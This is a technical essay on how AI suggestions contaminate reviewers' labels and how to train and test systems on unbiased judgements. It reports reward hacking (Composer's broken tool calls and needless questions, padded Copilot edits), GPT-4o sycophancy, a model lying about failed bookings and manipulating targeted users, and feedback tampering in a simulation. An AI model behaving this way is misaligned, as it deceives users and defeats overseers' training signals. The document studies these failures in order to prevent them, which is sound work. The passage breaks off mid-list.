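Recording a person's answer before the suggestion appears makes that answer a better label, but it can make the final decision worse. Huang and colleagues warn in their own protocol that a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor, and that checking the model's answer may only strengthen the accountant's attachment to that estimate. They haven't tested the protocol on accountants. Their proposed study would collect a first estimate in every condition, so it couldn't show whether collecting one helps or harms.

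Outside professional work, *First Impressions* (2026) finds that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary.

Suppose reviewers adopt 60% of suggestions shown immediately but only 30% of those shown after they record a first answer. If the model is right on 90% of reports and unaided reviewers on 80%, showing suggestions immediately gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% correct decisions, and recording first gives 83%. On a type of report that the model always gets wrong, showing suggestions immediately gives 32% and recording first gives 56%. Recording first therefore lowers accuracy slightly where the model is good and prevents many errors where it is bad. The company usually doesn't know in advance which types of report the model handles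 well.

The tool can reduce this drawback by changing how the suggestion appears. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to revisit only the cases where they and the model disagree. The tool could also show evidence instead of a recommendation. In experiments by Le and colleagues, participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. They decided more accurately, and followed the model's mistakes less, when they saw evidence for and against every option than when they saw a recommendation with its evidence, but they also rejected slightly more correct predictions. Participants did not record a first answer in those experiments, so combining that step with evidence for every option would need a separate test.

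The company can use both answers, the first as training data and the final one to settle the report at hand. In the running example, with an adoption probability of 0.6, 68% of the final answers would be "user error", so training on them would preserve the mistaken suggestion. But 80% of the first answers would be "defect", so training on those would change the suggestion in the next round.

Recording both answers also lets the company spot a problem before it retrains the system. If 80% of first answers contradict the suggestion on one type of report, the company can stop showing the suggestion for that type. It can also send an engineer the reports on which reviewers changed their answers before it tells a customer that they were at fault.

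The final answer is sometimes the better label, for instance when the suggestion leads a reviewer to a line in the report that they had missed. The reviewer's stated reason can help identify such cases but can't prove them, since people in choice-blindness experiments readily gave reasons for choices they had never made. A safer method is to highlight the missed line and send the report to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the suggestion. If that person also answers "user error", the company has an independent label that takes the missed line into account. The company can decide how much weight to give each kind of label when it trains the system.

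Recording an answer first takes more effort than approving a draft, because the reviewer has to work out every answer from scratch. Fogliato and colleagues found that it took no extra time, but both of their groups had to assess all 33 findings anyway. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Where drafts save a lot of time, the company can record first answers on a random share of reports and show suggestions immediately on the rest. If the adoption probability is 0.6, recording first answers on half the reports would exceed the 37.5% needed to correct the error, provided that earlier suggestions haven't shifted those answers.

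The reviewers also need to know that a changed answer won't count against them. If a manager scores them on how often their first answer matches their final one, they have a reason to stick with mistakes. If the manager scores them on agreement with the model, they have a reason to record a guess at its suggestion as their first answer, instead of their own judgement.

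## Turning reviewers' choices into a training signal

Recording first answers gives the company clean labels, but only on reports where reviewers take the extra step. Most of its log still consists of assisted choices, which cost nothing extra to collect. The company can train on those choices in three ways, or wait for later evidence:

| Training signal | What it assumes | When it is defensible |
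|---|---|---|
| Assisted choices as they stand | Suggestions rarely change answers, or change them for the better | The audit finds a low *a* for every type of report, or independent checks show that the model beats unaided reviewers on that type |
| Assisted choices, with more weight on unaided ones | The unaided labels are careful and cover the same reports | *a* is small, or too uncertain to correct for |
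| Assisted shares corrected for adoption | The company knows *a* for this type of report and this suggestion | A recent audit covers the type, and *a* is well below 1 |
| Later evidence, such as whether an edit survived | The outcome doesn't depend on the suggestion | Somebody checks the outcome independently, and soon enough to be useful |

Using assisted choices without correction is easier to justify when the aim is for people to accept the suggestions. A programmer, for example, may be glad to take a line of code they would have written differently. It is harder to justify when reviewers are identifying the cause of an incident, because the cause doesn't depend on which answer they found convenient.

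### Weighting and correcting the labels

The right weight for unaided labels depends on how far suggestions move the assisted ones. Take 1,000 assisted and 100 unaided labels for one type of report, with an unaided "user error" share of 0.2. Pooling them without weights gives the assisted labels 91% of the influence. To estimate the unaided share with the smallest expected squared error, the company should instead give them

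V₁ / (V₁ + V₂ + b²),

where V₁ and V₂ are the sampling variances of the unaided and assisted shares, and b = a(1 − p) is the bias that suggestions add. If *a* is 0.05, this comes to 47%, so each unaided label counts about 11 times as much as an assisted one. If *a* is 0.6, it comes to less than 1%, and the company might as well discard the assisted labels.

Alternatively, it can subtract the effect of the suggestion. Let *m* be 1 if the tool suggested the label in question and 0 if it didn't. The assisted share is then a·m + (1 − a)p, which rearranges to

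p = (share − a·m) / (1 − a).

When the tool suggests "user error", the share of 0.68 gives (0.68 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.20. When it suggests "defect", the share of 0.08 also gives 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20. If reviewers adopt the two suggestions at different rates, each calculation needs its own *a*.

Even when *a* is known exactly, the correction estimates *p* from 1,000 assisted labels of "user error" suggestions only as precisely as about 118 unaided labels would. Errors in *a* add more uncertainty. The audit described earlier put *a* between 0.53 and 0.67, which puts *p* between 0.03 and 0.32. That whole range is below one half, so the company could safely change the suggestion to "defect", but it couldn't say how many reviewers disagree. A current audit also measures *p* directly on its unaided reports, so the correction is most useful when *a* is stable enough to combine audits from several months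 or from similar types of report.

The formula doesn't show which reviewers adopted the suggestion. Of the 68 in 100 who answer "user error", 20 (29%) would have said so without the suggestion. All 32 who reject the suggestion would have said "defect". A training procedure that accepts fractional labels can count each acceptance as 0.29 "user error" and 0.71 "defect", and each rejection as "defect". This assumes that the reviewers who adopt the suggestion would otherwise have judged like the rest. If they adopt it mainly on unclear reports, the remaining answers come from clearer ones, and the corrected share will be wrong.

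### Waiting for later evidence

A later outcome can show whether the decision was right. For an incident report, this might be what a technician found on opening the product, or whether the replacement failed in the same way. For code, it might be how many characters of an accepted suggestion remain. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports this count at 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance.

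Whether accepted code survives later editing is better evidence of its quality than the keystroke that accepted it, but survival can also mislead. Code may survive because nobody reread it. A count of surviving characters also rises when suggestions get longer, even if programmers keep the same fraction. A reviewer's decision can also affect the outcome used to judge it. If a company tells customers that they misused the product, some will stop complaining, and their silence will look like confirmation. A finding from a technician who doesn't know what the tool suggested is stronger evidence, though the company may have to wait weeks for it.

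### Cursor's Tab model

Some companies skip labels and reward the model when users accept its suggestions. Cursor does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model varies its behaviour and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely.

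In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *r*, showing it earns on average

0.75r − 0.25(1 − r) = r − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

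This method needs data from the current version of the model, because a changed model makes different suggestions. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing fewer, which benefits people who dislike interruptions.

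The reward doesn't distinguish a suggestion that the programmer wanted from one that was merely convenient. Consider a suggestion that matches what the programmer would have written 10% of the time. If the programmer takes it for convenience in 20% of the other cases, its acceptance rate is

0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.28.

Showing the suggestion gives an average reward of 0.03. If programmers accepted only what they would have written themselves, the average would be −0.15, and the model would learn to show nothing. At the current rate of adoption for convenience, any suggestion that matches the programmer's unaided choice more than 6.25% of the time is worth showing. If that adoption rate exceeds 25%, every suggestion is worth showing.

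Cursor could show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of matching the unaided choice by raising the acceptance threshold to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. Rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection would set that threshold. But the rate of convenient adoption probably differs between a closing bracket and a 20-line function, so one adjustment wouldn't suit both.

### What else acceptance measures

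Acceptance also depends on the person and the interface. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted a larger share of earlier ones. They also tended to come after longer gaps between suggestions and in older versions of the editor.

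A small neural network given such features predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it appeared, with 92% accuracy on data balanced between acceptances and rejections. The developer's past acceptance ratio and the editor's version were among its most important inputs. Both are partly related to quality, since newer editors tended to run newer models and a developer may accept more because the model is good at their kind of work. Still, a system trained on pooled acceptances will partly learn which users tend to accept suggestions. Subtracting each reviewer's usual acceptance rate from the reward would remove some of that effect.

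Microsoft's tests show the influence of the interface more directly, because they held the model fixed. Copilot normally displays the first part of a suggestion while the rest is still arriving. When Microsoft turned this off for a random group of users, accepted suggestions per user fell by 10% and shown suggestions by 6.5%. In another test, Microsoft stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form. Explicit dismissals fell by 22%, and acceptances didn't change significantly. If the company changes its interface between two retraining rounds, it can't treat the difference in acceptance between them as a change in the model's quality.

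### Composer's two evasions

Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, edits files and runs commands. By March 2026, Cursor was training it on users' reactions too, in the five-hour rounds mentioned earlier. According to Jackson and colleagues, each round uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and ends with tests before release.

In randomized comparisons between versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are based on what users did later rather than whether they accepted an edit immediately. But these users had already seen the edits, so the measures can't show what they would have written alone.

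Training also produced two ways of avoiding a bad score:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer has to issue correctly formatted commands to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples.
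- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

The incident tool could develop the same fault. If the company discards every report on which the model answers "can't tell", a model trained on the remaining rewards may give that answer whenever a rejection is likely. The company should therefore keep those reports in the log and score them. The score shouldn't always be negative, because "can't tell" is sometimes the right answer.

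### Whether real users expose such tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a user with work to finish will notice that the work isn't done, which exposes the flaw in the reward.

Cursor's own examples support this only in part. Failed commands might well have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't affect training while Cursor discarded those examples. In the second case, Cursor credits its monitoring of the edit rate. A user who gets an unnecessary question may simply answer it. Real users can penalise a trick only if they notice it, dislike it and react in a way that affects the reward.

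Training on users' ratings can reinforce a fault that users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the behaviour in check.

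Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went with the favourable user data. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. Within two days, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

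So real use did expose the fault, which gives Cursor's argument some support. But users' ratings had helped cause the fault, and the trial with users had failed to stop it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

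Users can check code more easily than conversation because they can see when a program doesn't run, and they are unlikely to prefer one that doesn't. A misclassified incident report is harder to notice, much like an error in conversation. A reviewer who accepts the label "user error" may never learn that the seal had cracked.

### What GitHub Copilot's reward rests on

GitHub Copilot's 2026 model keeps acceptance out of the immediate reward. For each training example, the model produces several responses to a recorded editing situation, and an automatic grader gives each response 0 or 1. The grader has a *reference edit* for the situation, which may be "no edit". It works as follows:

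1. If the reference is "no edit", the response earns 1 for making no edit and 0 for making one.
2. If the reference contains an edit but the response doesn't, a language model judges whether staying silent was acceptable.
3. If both contain edits, the judge compares them on criteria such as correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's intent. The response passes with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.
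4. Rules can fail a response outright, for example if code that used to compile no longer does.

The reference alone determines the reward in the first case, which covers 21% of the examples in the main first-phase training set. In the other cases, it is an example of a good answer that the response doesn't have to match. Copilot's reward therefore depends more on the language model's judgement than on the reference edits. It doesn't depend on the programmer's reaction, because nobody sees the response.

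Programmers' acceptances still influence the model indirectly. Microsoft revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds so that its verdicts agreed better with programmers' past acceptances and dismissals. It used the same decisions as a benchmark for choosing between versions of the model. Finally, it tested 24 candidate versions on live users, measuring acceptances, dismissals and surviving characters. Each step favors whatever made programmers accept suggestions, including convenience, though much less directly than rewarding the model for every accepted suggestion would.

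Earlier models also influenced the references. Some references came from recorded edits, some from training data for older Copilot models, and some from the strongest version of the new model at the time, which extended existing examples by predicting further edits. If programmers made the recorded edits with suggestions on screen, those edits also include some choices influenced by the suggestions. Recording references with the tool switched off would avoid this.

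Models still cheated when the immediate reward didn't involve people. Microsoft tried adding a bonus for responses with several edits, but some models learned to pad their responses with trivial comments, and Microsoft removed the bonus. With the bonus, the median number of edits per response rose from 1.33 to 1.41, but the share of suggestions that the offline benchmark rated as acceptable fell from 34.4% to 30.7%. The comparison covered only nine versions with the bonus and nine without, and the versions also differed in other ways.

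### The incentive to change the judge

A system rewarded for acceptance can increase its reward by making better suggestions or by making reviewers more likely to adopt whatever it suggests. In the formula for the acceptance rate, a + (1 − a)p, *p* is now the chance that the suggestion matches the unaided choice. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 1 − a points to acceptance, and raising *a* by one point adds 1 − p. In the Tab example, with p = 0.1 and a = 0.2, a one-point gain in accuracy adds 0.8 points and a one-point gain in adoption adds 0.9. Adoption adds more than accuracy whenever *a* is larger than *p*, as happens when reviewers trust poor suggestions.

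Which route training takes also depends on how easy each one is. A classifier that can only output "defect" or "user error" has few ways to persuade reviewers, while a system that writes explanations can learn which phrases they approve. The training method matters too, because reinforcement learning on acceptance rewards a system for influencing reviewers further, whereas training a classifier to imitate past labels only reproduces the influence of old suggestions.

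*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn a goal while already acting on what they have learned. Its main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as a goal. Reward is easier to earn as a banker (10) than as a doctor (1). If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

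They call such a learning process *riggable*. To define this, let *h* be everything that the system does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process then assigns to the reward function *R*. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, meaning every way in which the system might behave. (The full definition requires this from any point in the history onwards.) The process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on fixed facts about the world, and the system's observations are merely evidence about those facts. In the example, this holds if both parents are certain to give the same answer.

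Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

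A riggable process can also make a system accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal, the child still asks her, because doing so yields a total of 9 instead of 1. In a small simulated world, a program that correctly predicted both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct standard.

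If the company treats the raw share of "user error" as reviewers' opinion, its estimate is 0.68 when the tool suggests "user error" and 0.08 when it suggests "defect". Label correction removes this dependence on the tool's suggestion, on average. With the correct *a* of 0.6, the corrected share is 0.20 either way. If the company estimated *a* at 0.5 instead, some of the dependence would remain, and the corrected shares would be 0.36 and 0.16.

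Armstrong and colleagues propose a general remedy based on a counterfactual. They imagine telling a system to pursue whatever goal somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The system could write the goal itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the system on. In the incident tool, the counterfactual is the reviewer's unaided judgement, which is what they would have said without the system. Recording that judgement before the reviewer sees the system's suggestions captures it for the current report, and reviewers who have never used the system come closest to the full counterfactual.

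### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how much the incentive can change a language model's behavior. They repeatedly retrained a model that its developer had trained to behave safely, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

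In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background information and behaved properly with the rest. An average *a* in the company's audit would hide a group that small. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are usually harder to target because the model has no information about them. The company can keep that protection by leaving reviewers' names and histories out of the model's input.

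Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the lies. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change, since they didn't reproduce the situations in which the model had learned to behave harmfully.

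Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that one setting is unrealistic because users have a good experience after taking harmful advice. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update is an example from a widely used product, though it involved excessive agreement rather than lies about bookings.

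### Decoupled approval

A company may still want to train on people's approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that removes one kind of influence. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same model. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor only about the second, called the *query*. It then trains on the supervisor's approval of the query.

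For example, the incident tool might either attach all the evidence to a report or leave out awkward details. Reviewers asked about the two practices would give the first 6 points out of 10 and the second 4. But shorter reports put reviewers in a good mood, so whenever the tool leaves details out, they rate whatever it asks about 3 points higher. If the tool currently does each half the time, the average ratings are:

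| Practice | True approval | Asked about the action taken | Asked about an independent query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach all the evidence | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Leave out awkward details | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

With ordinary training, leaving details out gets the higher rating because it produces the good mood that raises that rating. With decoupling, the good mood occurs half the time whichever practice is being rated, so both ratings rise by 1.5 points and their order stays correct.

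The general proof is short. Let *x* be the action taken, *k* the query and π(k) the model's probability of choosing *k*. The observed approval is δ(k) + c(x), where δ(k) is the true approval of the query and c(x) is the offset that the action causes. A *policy gradient* method, the kind that Cursor used for Tab, multiplies this approval by ∇ log π(k), the change in the model's parameters that makes *k* more likely. Because *x* and *k* are independent, the average update is

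E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c(x)] · E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k)] = Σₖ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σₖ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore cancels on average, although it still adds random variation to individual updates. In ordinary training, *k* and *x* are the same action, so the expectation can't be split in this way and the offset remains.

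Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a program collected apples. The world stored the program's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the program could push. These results compare how often it tampered with the blocks and how well it did at the real task:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
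| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the program couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of a program whose feedback was secure, but most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which scores each action immediately and so removes the incentive to set up later opportunities to tamper. The detector failed because the program learned to move the blocks a little at a time. The approval signal came from a pretrained program with no human weaknesses, and training ran for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise.

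### When a suggestion sways judgement of itself

The proof requires the offset to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because some actions raise approval specifically for themselves. Suggestions routinely do this, because a reviewer has to read an explanation to judge it, and a persuasive explanation raises its own rating.

Suppose reviewers would independently approve a plain explanation 50% of the time and a slick one 30% of the time. If they adopt the plain one with probability 0.1 and the slick one with probability 0.5, and otherwise judge independently, the approval rates are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. Training would therefore favour the slick explanation. Drawing the query independently doesn't prevent this, because the added approval comes from the query itself.

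Seeing one suggestion can also sway a reviewer's judgement of similar ones. Suppose a reviewer sees one suggestion for a report and then rates another, drawn independently, out of 10. True approval is 6 for "defect" and 4 for "user error", and a rating rises by 3 points if the displayed suggestion was in the same class. If the tool suggests "user error" with probability *q*, the average ratings are 4 + 3*q* for "user error" and 6 + 3(1 − *q*) for "defect". At *q* = 0.5, "defect" averages 7.5 and "user error" 5.5. At *q* = 0.9, "user error" averages 6.7 and "defect" 6.3, so training makes the wrong suggestion even more common. Decoupled approval can therefore lock in an error that is already common enough, which in this example means *q* above 5/6.

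It still helps against influences that affect all ratings equally, such as a good mood or a generous rating scale. To guard against the influence of the suggestion itself, the company needs an answer that the reviewer gave before seeing the suggestion. It can then give the model a reward of 1 if its suggestion matches that first answer and 0 otherwise. In the running example, "user error" would receive 0.2 on average and "defect" 0.8, whichever the tool displays afterwards. Persuading the reviewer would then not raise the reward on that report, though a shift in reviewers' habits could still raise it on later ones.

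This reward is harder to use for code or written explanations, because two good answers seldom match word for word. The company could switch suggestions off for a small random share of the work, record what people write, and have a grader compare the model's answers with those records, much as Copilot's grader uses its reference edits. The grader may have biases that a model can learn to exploit, but the model's suggestions would no longer influence people while they write the references.

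## Testing the retrained system on judgements it did not influence

Whichever training signal the company chooses, it has to check that each retrained model is better than the one it replaces. The easiest test data to get is the latest batch of reviewers' decisions, but the reviewers made them with suggestions on screen.

Suppose reviewers accept the model's suggestion regardless of its merit on a share *a* of reports and judge the rest for themselves. If the suggestions match unaided judgement on a share *q* of reports, they match assisted judgement on a share *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. With *a* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.80, that is 92%. If the next version raises *q* to 0.85, the share rises to 94%, so a real gain of five points looks like two. The share also rises to 94% if *q* stays at 0.80 and reviewers grow more trusting, with *a* rising to 0.7. A test on assisted labels therefore can't distinguish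 a better model from more trusting reviewers. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's F1 rose from .47 to .79 when the same tags were scored against assisted labels instead of unaided ones.

Old assisted labels cause a different problem, because they favour the model whose suggestions were on screen at the time. In the running example, 68% of the stored labels are "user error", so the faulty model would score 68% on them and a corrected model that suggests "defect" would score 32%. The company would then reject the corrected model.

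Medical researchers use the term "review bias" for a similar fault. Under a reporting guideline, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should state whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's output.

### Building an unassisted test set

An *unassisted test set* consists of items labelled by people who saw no suggestion. The company uses it only for testing and never for training:

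1. Draw reports at random from everything that arrives, without looking at the model's scores.
2. Have several people label each report separately, without suggestions. The never-exposed group is the best source.
3. Store each person's vote as well as the majority.
4. Record the provenance of every label, meaning which model version, if any, was visible when the person chose it.
5. Keep these reports, and near-copies of them, out of the training data.
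6. Replace part of the set on a schedule, perhaps a quarter of it every three months.

Collecting several labels per report is worth the cost. If "defect" is the correct label and 20% of unaided reviewers choose "user error", a perfect model would score only 80% against single labels. It would score 94% against the majority of five labels, which Schroeder and colleagues used for their baseline. Voting reduces the errors because the reviewers haven't all read the same suggestion. When the votes split 3 to 2, an engineer's examination of the product is better evidence than a sixth vote.

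Provenance needs an explicit value for "no suggestion shown", since an empty field could also mean that the software failed to log a suggestion. The company should record provenance for training labels too. Then, if a version turns out to be faulty, the company can find every label reviewers produced while looking at its suggestions.

The test set needs refreshing because products and customers change, and because a team that keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the same reports will, over time, select versions that happen to suit those reports. The company can still compare rounds if it keeps its old models and runs them on the new reports.

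### What 400 items can detect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as a random sample of all the items the model might face. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 400 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 percentage points and the margin is about 4, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 84%.

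If the company tested two versions on separate sets of 400, the margin on the difference between them would be about 5.5 points. It does better by running both on the same reports. Only the reports that exactly one version gets right then say anything about which is better. If these make up a share *d* of the set, the smallest difference that the test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(d/n).

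The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection.

| Items | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,600 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 8,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two designs on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. Testing both models on the same items typically required less than half as many items as the other design. Even so, small tests are often inconclusive. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works through a comparison on 200 items, on 35 of which one version was right and the other wrong. That test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points,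 so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

With 400 items, the company will usually detect an update that lowers accuracy by five percentage points, but it will detect a one-point loss only about one time in ten. If every round loses one point, comparing each version with its predecessor may always miss the decline. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed early one. After five such rounds the total loss is five points, and the test has roughly a three in four chance of detecting it if the two versions differ in correctness on 15% of the items.

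An overall score can also hide a fault in one type of report. If a type makes up 5% of all reports, only about 20 of the 400 items will be of that type. Twenty items are enough to reveal a suggestion that is always wrong, but not a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. The company can add extra reports of important types and give them less weight in the overall score. But if it checks 20 types at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm per round and confirm any alarm on fresh reports.

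All these figures assume that the items are independent. In one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Similarly, forty reports about one bad batch of seals provide much less information than forty reports about separate incidents.

### Wu's reward-model experiment

A test with clean labels may fail to reveal contaminated training data if it counts only right and wrong answers. Wu, whose choice-blindness study came up earlier, took a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of AI answers, each labelled with the preferred answer. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the pairs, trained reward models on each version, and tested them on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion.

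*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. The *reward margin* is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's, averaged over the test pairs. The margin halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. A company with 400 test items would probably have missed the first two drops.

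The two measures diverge because random swaps weaken a preference long before they reverse it. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. These models treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other, which here is 1.39. If 30% of the labels are swapped, the share preferring A becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and the log-odds fall to 0.49. The score difference shrinks by almost two thirds, but A still scores higher.

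A smaller margin is not harmful in itself, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Wu therefore also tested *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to select among them, and graded the selected answers with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit over a random choice shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%.

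Complete failure at 50% is expected, because labels swapped half the time contain no information, and accuracy had also fallen to chance by then. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as N grew, even at 50%, which is the more useful finding. This is true of any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A company that judges its system by the system's own score will therefore see progress even when the system hasn't improved.

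Comparing a corrupted model with a clean one, pair by pair, detected 20% corruption every time and 10% corruption in 64% of attempts. Wu points out that developers rarely have a clean model to compare with. The incident company could train one on its unaided labels alone, but with less data, that model would make more mistakes of its own.

Random swaps probably understate the damage that suggestions do, because suggestions push everyone in the same direction and have the most influence where people are unsure. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared. Swapping the same number among the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

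In the running example, which is more extreme, *a* = 0.6 and suggestions change 48% of the labels on one type of report. If that type makes up 5% of all reports, suggestions have changed only 2.4% of the company's labels. These changes would hardly matter if they were spread at random, but concentrated in one type they are enough to make the model wrong on that type every time.

### Warning signs between rounds

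The most informative figure to track is the gap between the model's agreement with assisted reviewers and with unaided ones on the same kind of report. Dividing this gap by 1 − q, as in the audit, gives *a*. If agreement with unaided reviewers stays at 80% while agreement with assisted ones rises from 86% to 92%, *a* has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 and the model hasn't improved.

Shrinking variety in the labels is another sign of contamination. For the list of 44 faults, the company can measure variety by squaring each fault's share of the labels, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Two equally common faults give 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.2. A fall may be genuine, for instance when one bad batch causes most of the month's incidents. In that case, the variety of the same month's unaided labels should fall too.

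Rising acceptance is a warning sign too if technicians who open the products keep finding the same number of wrong diagnoses.

A sudden change in any of these figures may have nothing to do with the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a hospital model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to about 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much wider group of patients. Among the original group, the number was only 22.

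### When to hold back or reverse an update

The company should write its rule before it sees the results, because a team that has spent weeks on an update will find reasons to release it. The update shouldn't go out if any of these is true:

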